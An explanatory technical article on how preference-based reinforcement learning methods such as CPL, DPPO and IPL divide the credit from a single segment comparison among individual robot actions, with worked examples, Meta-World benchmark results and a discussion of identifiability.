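# Credit assignment from segment-level comparisons to individual robot actions

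## Why does a preferred segment not say which action was good?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task through human comparisons. A person watches two pieces of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to produce more behaviour like it. Researchers use this approach for tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to score. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that turns sensor readings into a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious formula.

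A robot arm might have to open a drawer, for example. At each time step, its computer receives a *state*, a list of numbers describing where the hand and the drawer are, and sends out an *action*, here a small hand movement and a gripper command. The *policy* is the function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions from one whole attempt. A *segment* is a short run of k consecutive steps from a trajectory. A *comparison* is a single label recording which of two segments a person prefers.

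Suppose the person sees two segments of 64 steps each. In the first, the robot's hand swings wide, knocks against the cabinet, corrects itself, takes hold of the handle and pulls the drawer open. In the second, the hand moves straight to the handle, but the gripper closes on air and the drawer stays shut. Almost anyone would pick the first, even though the robot should unlearn its clumsy approach and keep the neat approach from the second. That choice gives a single bit of information about 128 actions. *Credit assignment* is the job of deciding how much each action contributed to its segment being preferred or rejected, which the label doesn't directly show.

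### Why people judge stretches of behaviour

One alternative is to ask people to compare single actions, which *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) considers. If a person compares two actions in the same state with the long-run outcome in mind, the algorithm only has to pick the preferred action in each state and generalize to states it hasn't seen. But the person has to foresee how the task will go after each action. Whether moving the hand two centimetres to the left is good depends on what the arm does next. Comparing whole trajectories is much easier for people because they can see the outcome, but, as Wirth and colleagues point out, the algorithm then has to work out which states or actions were responsible.

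The robot's body makes single actions even harder to judge. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people struggle to tell whether an action in a given state is good when the robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human's. Some actions also do not show on video. The standard simulated walking tasks penalise large joint torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque.

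Experiments by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 made short clips the usual unit of feedback for this kind of learning. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

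"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested single frames, and found that matching the results from clips would take significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest clip for which judging time grew in proportion to length. That choice was based on how long raters took, so it doesn't show which length best suits the learning algorithm.

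### How a label turns into an equation

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a rule that links them to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each segment σ a score S(σ) and sets the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 at

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)}+e^{S(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma_1)-S(\sigma_2))}}$$

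The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring segment depends only on the gap between the two segments' scores, as in chess ratings. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues treated one answer in ten as a coin toss, since people make some mistakes however large the gap.

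Credit assignment becomes difficult when a segment's score is the sum of its steps' scores, because different step scores can give the same total. The successful drawer segment consists of an approach, a grasp, a pull and a hold. One learner might score these −3, +2, +4 and 0, and another might score them +3, 0, 0 and 0. Both totals are 3, so if the fumbled segment scores 0, both learners predict the human's choice with 95% probability and have the same training loss. But the second learner gives all the credit to the approach, when the robot knocked into the cabinet.

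*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from whole segments, illustrates this ambiguity with five-step segments in which several quite different divisions of credit give the same sums and the same label. More data can narrow the choice. For example, the second learner's theory becomes less plausible if people also reject segments in which the arm hits the cabinet and then fails. Whether enough comparisons always identify the right division is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what the step scores represent.

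### Adding up rewards, or adding up mistakes

Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for this. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s. The *value* V(s) of a state is the total reward a robot can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the robot first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference,

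$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

and it measures how much better or worse the action is than following the policy from that state. When the policy in question is the best possible one, these quantities carry a star. A\*(s, a) is then zero for a best action and negative for every other.

The *partial-return model* takes the step scores to be rewards, so that S(σ) = Σ r(s, a) and people tend to prefer the segment with the larger reward sum. Christiano and colleagues used it, and most later work followed them. The *regret model*, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed as a replacement, takes the step scores to be optimal advantages:

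$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=-\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

Under this model people tend to prefer the segment whose actions fall less short of the best possible ones.

The partial-return and regret models make different predictions on a grid where every move earns a reward of −1 until the player reaches a goal. Suppose one segment consists of two moves that are the best available, another consists of two bad moves, and neither reaches the goal. Both reward sums are −2, so the partial-return model predicts that each segment is equally likely to be preferred. The good segment has regret 0. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), gives the bad segment's regret as 4, because each move away wastes one step and requires another to undo. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the good segment. Hejna, Rafailov and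 colleagues point out in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2024) that reward sums also fail to separate segments when the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. Two segments that both miss the goal sum to zero, even if one heads towards it and the other heads away. In the drawer task, a segment with the hand resting on the handle would have the same sum as one with the hand drifting off towards the ceiling.

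In the one setting where Knox and colleagues checked, the regret model predicted human preferences better than the partial-return model. They taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with payoffs in dollars, and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 players who had understood it. On a measure of prediction error where pure guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The difference is real but modest, and a grid with four possible moves is much simpler than a robot arm. The regret model also relies on the assumption that people can recognise good play and that they judge the decision rather than the luck in its outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are instructed. Hejna and colleagues found that their regret-based method did poorly on one set of human labels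 for a simulated walking robot, and they blamed the labeller, a single person following rules drawn up in advance.

Under the regret model, a preference label still doesn't identify the good actions in a segment, even though the model is built from advantages, which each measure a single action. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the drawer is open, and a perfect arm would need 40 steps from the start of either segment. The clumsy arm opens the drawer after 55 steps, so its regret is 55 − 40 = 15, all of it due to the approach; the grasp and the pull were faultless. The fumbling arm still needs 20 steps when its 64-step segment ends, so its regret is 64 + 20 − 40 = 44. The viewer prefers the clumsy arm's segment because 15 is less than 44, but the label doesn't record that the approach accounts for all 15.

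When actions have predictable results, the algebra makes this very plain. Knox and colleagues show that the values of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

A person could therefore judge a segment's regret perfectly from its start state, its end state and the reward in between, without evaluating any single action.

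The first term in that formula addresses an older worry about comparing trajectories that start from different states. Wirth and colleagues thought credit assignment was especially hard in this case, because the preference might reflect a lucky start, and they knew of no algorithm that could handle it. Most clips in the 2017 experiments started from different states, and training still succeeded. The regret model subtracts the value of the starting state, so a hand that begins next to the handle gets no credit for that position. But a viewer who is impressed by the easy start will still produce a misleading label.

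### Two routes to a policy

The classic procedure has two stages. First, the algorithm fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each action in each state a number, so that the numbers tend to add up to more over preferred segments. Then ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes this predicted reward. The credit given to each step can be inspected directly, and it is often wrong. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted predicted against true reward for a simulated hopping robot and found that the model had missed much of the structure. Taranovic and colleagues attribute such failures to training the model on sums over segments but then using its predictions for single steps during reinforcement learning.

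A *direct method* skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons. One practical advantage is that it can be smaller and faster to train. In tests on camera images, the direct method of Hejna and colleagues needed 2.1 million parameters and 10.2 hours of training, while a competing two-stage method needed 9.6 million and 16.5 hours. But direct methods still assign credit to individual actions, because a policy is a distribution over single actions. To fit it to a comparison, the algorithm has to raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others, each by a definite amount, and those amounts are an assignment of credit. Taranovic and colleagues write that direct methods implicitly avoid the reward assignment problem, which is right in the narrow sense that nobody has to estimate a reward for each step.

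The method of An and colleagues shows how the choice gets made. They measure how far a policy π is from a segment by averaging over its steps:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert\big]$$

Here a_t is the action the robot took at step t and ã is one the policy might take in the same state. The score in the Bradley-Terry formula is −d, so training moves the policy towards the preferred segment and away from the rejected one. All 64 actions have equal weight, so the swing into the cabinet influences the policy as much as the grasp does, unless other comparisons counteract this. An and colleagues criticise reward models because people may attend to only one part of a segment. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to their own average. Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning also starts from a sum over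 the segment, and replaces the advantages in the regret model with the policy's own log-probabilities.

The 2017 survey already described this difficulty as the *temporal credit assignment problem*, and *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) cites work on it going back to 2012. The method in the 2019 paper counts how often each trajectory visits each combination of state and action, subtracts one trajectory's counts from the other's, and uses Bayesian linear regression to infer which combinations explain the labels. Combinations that occur equally often in both trajectories cancel out, so the learner gets no information about them from that comparison. Novoseller and colleagues also proved what they believed to be the first performance guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, a bound on *cumulative regret*.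 This is the total reward lost while learning and is unrelated to the regret model of human judgement. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, but an arm that moves continuously hardly ever visits the same combination twice.

### Meta-World, the usual test bench

Most experiments on direct methods for robots use Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks for the Sawyer robot arm. Some tasks require only pushing, others require grasping, and drawer-open combines the two (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, *Meta-World+*, 2025). An action consists of four numbers: three for the change in the hand's position and one for the force of the gripper (*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, 2026). The policy does not command the arm's seven joints individually. In the current version, the state is a list of 39 numbers, and an attempt lasts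 at most 500 steps and ends with a record of success or failure (*To Retain or to Adapt?*, 2026). A 64-step segment therefore covers about an eighth of a full-length attempt and contains 256 action numbers.

Researchers report the share of attempts that succeed, but these shares are not always comparable across papers because the benchmark's maintainers replaced its reward formulas without clear notice. When McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithm on a set of ten tasks, it succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones.

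In these experiments, a program usually labels the segments instead of a person. Hejna and colleagues trained policies on six tasks to a success rate of roughly 50%, recorded 2,500 attempts with each and cut out 64-step segments at random. They then trained a separate expert policy on each task until it always succeeded, and used its value estimates to compute which segment had the lower regret. The labels therefore follow the regret model by construction, which suits a method derived from that model. But the labels also depended on how the team estimated advantages. They tried four theoretically equivalent methods, and on the drawer task any two agreed on only 62% to 74% of labels, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose the method that adds up the rewards and compares the value of the first state with that of the last.

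## How does a direct method divide one label among many actions?

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), the direct method of Hejna and colleagues, trains a policy with a rule derived algebraically from the regret model. The rule gives every action in a segment nearly the same credit.

### From advantages to log-probabilities

The regret model scores a segment by adding up the optimal advantages of its actions. Hejna and colleagues include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that can make later steps count for less:

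$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A\* is unknown because it depends on a reward that exists only in the viewer's head. A network could be trained to estimate A\* from the comparisons, and a policy could then be derived from it, but the network's estimates would not automatically satisfy a constraint that advantages must obey. CPL avoids this problem by using a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

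The maximum-entropy version adds to the usual reward a bonus for keeping several options open, so the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The term −log π is large for improbable actions, so a policy earns more of the bonus by spreading its probability. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective no longer picks the top action every time. It takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's Q-value:

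$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The second step uses the fact that the value of a state, with the bonus included, is α times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives the identity on which CPL rests, which Hejna and colleagues credit to a 2010 work by Ziebart:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

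With α = 1, an action the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one it takes one time in twenty has −3.0. For a robot arm with continuous movements, π is a probability density and an integral replaces the sum.

CPL now substitutes α log π for the advantage in the regret model. A segment's score becomes

$$S_\pi(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability P that the viewer prefers the segment σ⁺ that they did prefer to the segment σ⁻ that they rejected. Training minimizes

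$$L=-\log P,\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_\pi(\sigma^+)-S_\pi(\sigma^-))}}$$

The policy is the only part of the loss that needs training. The constraint on advantages, that e^{A/α} must sum to 1 over the actions in each state, is met automatically because these terms are the policy's action probabilities.

Hejna and colleagues use this to prove that any policy CPL learns is the optimal policy for some reward function, by taking the reward to be α log π. This guarantee is limited, because a policy that swings the arm into the cabinet is also optimal for some reward function, namely one that rewards that motion. They also show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method for training chatbots, is the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. DPO in this form treats a chatbot's whole reply as one action, so there is no credit to divide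 within the reply.

### The weight on each action

To see how CPL divides credit, take the gradient of the loss. Training moves the policy in the opposite direction, −∇L, because that lowers the loss. The derivative of −log P with respect to the gap between the two scores is −(1 − P). The chain rule then gives

$$-\nabla L=\alpha(1-P)\Big[\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t^+|s_t^+)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t^-|s_t^-)\Big]$$

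The factor α(1 − P) is the same for every action in the pair. For two 64-step segments, it sets the weight on all 128 log-probabilities, with a plus sign for the preferred segment and a minus sign for the rejected one. This weight doesn't depend on whether an action helped to open the drawer, so the clumsy approach is reinforced as much as the pull that followed it.

Only γ^t varies from step to step, and it depends on an action's position in the segment rather than on how good the action is. If γ were 0.99, the last of 64 actions would have 53% of the weight of the first, so the robot's approach would get more credit than its pull. Hejna and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, so all the weights were equal.

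The factor 1 − P measures how much the label contradicts the current policy. If the policy already makes the preferred segment far more likely, P is close to 1 and the comparison has almost no effect. The more the policy favours the rejected segment, the closer the weight gets to its maximum of α. This focuses training on comparisons that the policy still gets wrong. However, a label that a viewer entered by mistake can also get close to the maximum weight, and it then pushes all 128 actions in the wrong direction.

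Actions whose log-probabilities have equal weights can still move the policy by different amounts. For the Meta-World tasks, Hejna and colleagues used a policy that outputs one preferred action π(s) with a fixed random spread around it, and computed the log-probability of a recorded action a as −‖π(s) − a‖². The gradient with respect to π(s) is 2(a − π(s)), so a recorded action has more effect the further it is from the policy's current choice. If the wide swing is four times as far from that choice as the pull on the handle, its gradient is four times as large. Unusual actions in a preferred segment therefore have more influence on the policy, whether or not they were good.

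### A three-step example

In a shortened version of the drawer task, both segments begin in the same state. In the preferred segment, the hand swings wide, grasps the handle and pulls. In the rejected one, it moves straight to the handle, closes the gripper too early and pulls back empty. If α and γ are both 1, a segment's score is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities, and P is the preferred segment's product divided by the sum of the two products.

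Suppose the policy currently gives the three preferred actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the three rejected actions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The other actions in the starting state have a combined probability of 0.3, and every later state has one alternative action. The product of the probabilities is 0.05 for the preferred segment and 0.10 for the rejected one, so P = 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 and the shared weight is 0.67. The table shows the result of one training step of size 1 for a simple policy that stores a separate score for each action in each state and converts the scores to probabilities with the exponential formula.

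| Action | Segment | Weight | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing wide | preferred | +0.67 | 20% | 41% |
| Grasp the handle | preferred | +0.67 | 50% | 66% |
| Pull | preferred | +0.67 | 50% | 66% |
| Move straight to the handle | rejected | −0.67 | 50% | 27% |
| Close the gripper too early | rejected | −0.67 | 40% | 23% |
| Pull back empty | rejected | −0.67 | 50% | 34% |

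Measured by the loss, this is a large improvement, since P has risen from 33% to 89%. An engineer would also want four of the six changes. But the robot is now twice as likely to swing wide and about half as likely to approach the handle neatly.

A further comparison can correct the error if it isolates the approach. Suppose the viewer next sees two successful attempts that share the same grasp and pull, one after a straight approach and the other after a wide swing, and prefers the straight one. The shared grasp and pull enter the update with opposite signs and cancel, so only the two approaches change. P is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.41) = 0.40, so the weight is 0.60. One step raises the straight approach to 48% and lowers the swing to 22%. After two labels, both are roughly back where they began, but the learner has kept what it learned about grasping and pulling.

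CPL relies on other comparisons to correct its errors. An action's total credit is the sum of its positive and negative weights over all the pairs it appears in, so a bad action loses credit overall if it appears more often in rejected segments than in preferred ones. Two attempts on a real robot arm rarely pass through identical states, so whether the positive and negative weights cancel depends on the neural network treating similar states alike. Even then, several policies may fit the same comparisons equally well.

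### Weakening the push against rejected actions

The CPL loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it stays the same if the policy makes both recorded segments less probable by the same factor. The lost probability must move to other movements, which can include ones that were never recorded or judged.

Hejna and colleagues prevent this with a *bias regulariser*, a number λ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rejected segment's score:

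$$P_\lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_\pi(\sigma^+)-\lambda S_\pi(\sigma^-))}}$$

If both scores now fall by δ, the gap between them shrinks by (1 − λ)δ and the loss rises. Among policies with the same original loss, the new loss favours those that keep the recorded actions probable.

The factor λ also changes the gradient. Preferred actions have weight α(1 − P_λ)γ^t and rejected actions have −λα(1 − P_λ)γ^t, so with λ = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the push away from a rejected action is half as strong as the pull towards a preferred one. In the three-step example, P_λ is 0.14 before training. Setting λ to 0.5 raises the weight on the swing, the grasp and the pull from 0.67 to 0.86 and reduces the weight against the three rejected actions from 0.67 to 0.43. The update therefore discourages the neat approach less, but it also reinforces the clumsy approach more.

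The regulariser keeps the policy close to the recordings, but it also disturbs the cancellation CPL needs to assign credit. When the same action occurs in both segments of a pair, its two weights now add up to a positive number, α(1 − λ)(1 − P_λ)γ^t. With λ below 1, the policy therefore learns to imitate a bad habit that is equally common in good and bad attempts, which would otherwise receive no net credit from such pairs. On the drawer task, Hejna and colleagues tried λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that CPL generally worked at all three values, though more careful tuning would have improved their results.

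In these experiments, CPL also began with *behaviour cloning*, training the policy to copy all the recorded segments, good and bad, for the first 200,000 of 500,000 steps. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Distances in place of probabilities

CPL's regulariser comes from direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), a method by An and colleagues. DPPO scores a segment as the negative of the policy's average distance from the recorded actions. The same calculation as before gives each of the k actions in the preferred segment a weight of (1 − P)/k, with the 1/k appearing because DPPO takes an average where CPL takes a sum.

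DPPO is derived without a model of regret or reward, yet its loss closely resembles the CPL loss that Hejna and colleagues used on Meta-World. Both losses compare the policy's output with the recorded action at every step, but CPL squares the distance between them and DPPO does not. An and colleagues used DPPO with policies that output a single action in each state, and the gradient of an unsquared distance has the same length however far away the recorded action is. The wide swing and the pull on the handle therefore affect the policy equally strongly under DPPO, whereas under CPL the action farther from the policy's output has a stronger effect.

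The other main part of DPPO supplies more comparisons for training. An and colleagues first train a *preference predictor*, a network that takes in two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer. The predictor then labels pairs from a much larger set of recordings that no human has judged, and the policy learns from those labels. Because the predictor compares whole segments, it does not have to score each step. Without a correction, it sometimes predicted strong preferences between nearly identical stretches of the same recording, so An and colleagues penalized it for departing from 50% when two segments largely overlapped.

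With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, DPPO did well against two-stage methods. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, it averaged 75.7 on two datasets for a simulated hand turning a pen, while the better of two versions of a two-stage method reached 48.0. Algorithms with access to the true reward averaged no more than 52.6. An and colleagues suspect that learning values is difficult in this task because each action consists of 24 numbers. But DPPO depends heavily on the unlabelled recordings. When Taranovic and colleagues ran it without them on Meta-World, with 500 comparisons, it did worse than every other method on every task. It succeeded in 9% of attempts at sweeping an object into a hole and 1% at inserting a peg.

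Distance-like scores are also useful for newer robot policies that provide no convenient log-probability. A diffusion policy, for example, generates a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) trains such policies with a variant of CPL that replaces the log-probability with the error in removing the noise. On one simulated task, putting a can of soup and a can of sauce into a basket, this raised the success rate from 18% to 65%. Computing the loss at every step of a segment took too much memory, a problem Hejna and colleagues had already noted for CPL with long segments.

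### Linking the steps through a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, proposed a method (IPL) that can give different credit to different actions in the same segment. It trains a Q-function on the comparisons and derives the policy from that. The Bellman equation says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, s′. Rearranged, it gives the reward that a Q-function implies:

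$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

IPL adds up these implied rewards over each segment, puts the sums into the partial-return model and adjusts Q until the predicted preferences match the labels. Meanwhile it trains V so that the value of a state leans towards the Q-values of the better actions recorded there. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, each with its own weight:

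$$w(s,a)=e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

The comparison alone still doesn't distinguish between steps within a segment. It pushes the implied reward of every step in the preferred segment up with weight 1 − P and that of every step in the rejected segment down with the same weight, just as in CPL apart from the factor α. The difference comes from states that several recordings share. In the drawer task, both the wide swing and the neat approach bring the hand beside the handle. If other data show that a grasp and a pull from there earn a lot of reward, that state gets a high value, and the Bellman equation passes the value back to both approaches. The neat approach can then get credit for reaching that state even though its segment ended in failure.

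Suppose Q is 4 for the neat approach and 3 for the swing, and V in the starting state is close to 4. With β = 4, the setting that Hejna and Sadigh used for Meta-World, the neat approach has a weight of about 1 and the swing about e⁻⁴, or 0.02. The swing would have little effect on the policy, even though it came from the preferred segment. This works only if the Q-values are accurate, but they come from the same ambiguous labels.

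IPL needs a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards. Without it, Q can grow without limit during training, because adding a constant to every reward changes Q but not the predicted preferences. On recordings of a simulated hopping robot, removing the penalty cut the normalized score from 74 to 10. The penalty also affects how credit is divided. If three steps must share a total reward of 3, the penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 when each step gets 1, but 9 when one step gets it all. Where the data don't determine the split, IPL therefore tends to spread the reward evenly, and a single decisive grasp may get too little credit.

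Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a two-stage method on five Meta-World tasks, using 25-step segments that a program labelled according to the true reward. On the drawer task, IPL reached 62% with 500 comparisons and 97% with 4,000, while the two-stage method reached 66% and 95%. On an assembly task, neither exceeded 6%. The similar results are unsurprising because both methods pass credit between steps through the Bellman equation. IPL doesn't need a separate reward network, and its results varied less between runs in most of these tests. But its implied rewards shift while the policy is still learning from them, and Hejna and Sadigh describe the resulting instability as a core limitation.

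### How well equal credit works in practice

CPL performs surprisingly well on Meta-World, given that it cannot distinguish the good actions in a segment from the bad ones. For each task, the main experiment divided 20,000 segments of 64 steps into 10,000 pairs and labeled each pair using the trained expert's value estimates. Hejna and colleagues mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, a two-stage method whose second stage is implicit Q-learning, which learns from fixed recordings. They also tested a simpler approach that first imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table gives success rates in percent, with the rate of the original recordings for reference.

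| Task | Recordings | Copying preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer open | 60.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 |

CPL beat P-IQL on five of the six tasks, clearly on three and narrowly on the drawer and plate tasks. Its lead over copying is more informative about credit, because copying also treats all the actions in a preferred segment alike. Unlike CPL, copying doesn't push the policy away from rejected segments or adjust its weights to how surprising a label is. CPL averaged 68% against 51% for copying, so those two features made a large difference even with the credit spread evenly.

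These figures are from 2023 and somewhat overstate every method's performance because they use the best point of each averaged training curve. P-IQL did slightly better than CPL on four of the six tasks when the policy worked from camera images. CPL won on all six with state inputs, a smaller set of 2,500 segments and all-pairs labelling.

One person would need about eleven hours without breaks to label ten thousand comparisons at four seconds each. Later tests with fewer labels have been less favourable to CPL. Taranovic and colleagues compared methods on ten Meta-World tasks in 2026. With 50 comparisons, CPL averaged 42.9%, below P-IQL at 48.9%, IPL at 45.7% and even plain behaviour cloning at 46.2%. With 500 comparisons, it averaged 67.6%, above behaviour cloning at 57.3% and IPL at 59.8% but still below P-IQL at 70.7%. We would expect this pattern if CPL needs many comparisons for its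 misplaced credit to cancel out, but the averages can't establish the cause.

The two sets of experiments differ in more than the number of labels. Taranovic and colleagues drew their segments equally from four policies of different quality, while Hejna and colleagues used a single mediocre policy for each task. Taranovic and colleagues also ran CPL with its recommended settings, which Hejna and colleagues had tuned for 10,000 comparisons, so the tuning may explain some of the shortfall at 50 comparisons.

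Results with human labels were also mixed. Taranovic and colleagues asked ten people to judge 50 pairs for each of two tasks and trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On the button task, CPL succeeded 48% of the time and behaviour cloning 45%. On the door task, CPL succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 76% for IPL. Hejna and colleagues had also seen a need for more comparisons when they tested CPL on 100 or 500 human labels for simulated walking and hopping robots, so they used a preference predictor, an idea borrowed from DPPO, to label many more pairs before training the policy.

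## Can comparisons of segments identify the good actions at all?

A single label can't determine which actions in a segment deserve credit, but thousands of labels together might. In theory, under strong assumptions, unlimited comparisons would determine the advantage of every action. The comparisons in a real dataset almost never do, so choosing among the credit assignments that fit the labels requires something besides the labels.

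Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. Reward functions often aren't identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several can fit the same feedback equally well even with infinite data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *feasible set* for all the rewards that fit. The ambiguity is harmless if all these rewards lead to the same actions, but it matters for the drawer task if one credits the grasp and another credits the collision with the cabinet.

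### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the viewer's optimal policy from unlimited comparisons. They get from whole segments to single actions using the fact that action probabilities sum to 1 in every state.

Set α and γ to 1. Let A\* be the true advantages and let Â = log π̂ be the advantages implied by the policy π̂ that CPL learns. Write A\*(σ) and Â(σ) for their sums over a segment. With unlimited labels, the loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted preference probability equals the true one for every pair of segments. That probability depends only on the gap between two scores, so the gaps must match. In exponential form:

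$$e^{\hat A(\sigma_1)}\,e^{A^*(\sigma_0)}=e^{A^*(\sigma_1)}\,e^{\hat A(\sigma_0)}$$

Now we fix everything in σ₁ except its last action and sum this equation over every action the robot could have taken in the last state. On the left, e^{Â(σ₁)} is the product of the action probabilities under π̂. The probabilities in the last state sum to 1, so the last factor disappears. The same happens on the right, because e^{A\*} is the action probability under the optimal policy. This leaves the same equation with σ₁ one action shorter.

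Repeating this step removes all of σ₁ and leaves e^{A\*(σ₀)} = e^{Â(σ₀)}. Â and A\* therefore give the same total for σ₀, not only the same difference between the two segments' totals. Removing actions from the end of σ₀ in the same way leaves a single action, so Â(s, a) = A\*(s, a).

As written, the step is exact only for γ = 1, because discounting raises the last probability to a power and these powers do not sum to 1. A shorter argument works for any positive γ. If two segments are identical until their last actions, the identical parts cancel, so the fraction of viewers who prefer one segment determines the ratio between the probabilities of the two last actions. With γ = 1, if 80% of viewers prefer the segment that ends in a grasp to the one in which the gripper closes on air, the grasp must be four times as probable as closing on air. If the robot has no other option in that state,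 the probabilities are 80% and 20%.

This argument uses pairs of segments that differ in a single action. Such pairs are available because the theorem assumes that viewers repeatedly compare every feasible segment with every other one. For an arm that moves continuously, there are infinitely many segments. The theorem also assumes that the policy network can represent any policy, that the learner knows γ, and that labels follow the regret model, including its noise. The noise helps reveal how much better one action is than another, because a viewer who always picked the better segment would show only which action is better.

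Knox and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds even without noise. A segment has zero regret only if all its actions are optimal. A complete ranking therefore has exactly these zero-regret segments at the top, and together they contain every optimal action.

Under the partial-return model, even unlimited comparisons of segments can leave the right behaviour undetermined. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change preferences between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If an attempt ends when the drawer opens, raising the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it best to leave the drawer shut forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem appeared dramatically in their experiments. It disappears when all attempts have the same length. CPL also avoids it, because adding a constant to every log-probability would mean the probabilities no longer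 sum to 1.

Comparisons of whole attempts determine more. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), drawing on results from Skalse and colleagues, explains that unlimited noisy comparisons of complete state sequences determine each sequence's total reward, up to a constant shared by all sequences. That is enough to determine the optimal policy, even though the reward for each step can remain ambiguous.

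### What a real dataset leaves open

Hejna and colleagues also rewrite the CPL loss as a logistic regression, which makes the remaining ambiguity easy to see. List the log-probability of every action in every state in one long column, log π. Each comparison i becomes a row of numbers x_i, with 1 for each action in the preferred segment, −1 for each action in the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, the loss is

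$$L=\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-\alpha\,x_i\cdot\log\pi}\big)$$

The policy affects the loss only through the products x_i · log π, so a change u to the log-probabilities does not alter the loss if x_i · u = 0 for every comparison i. The set of all such changes is the *null space* of the data.

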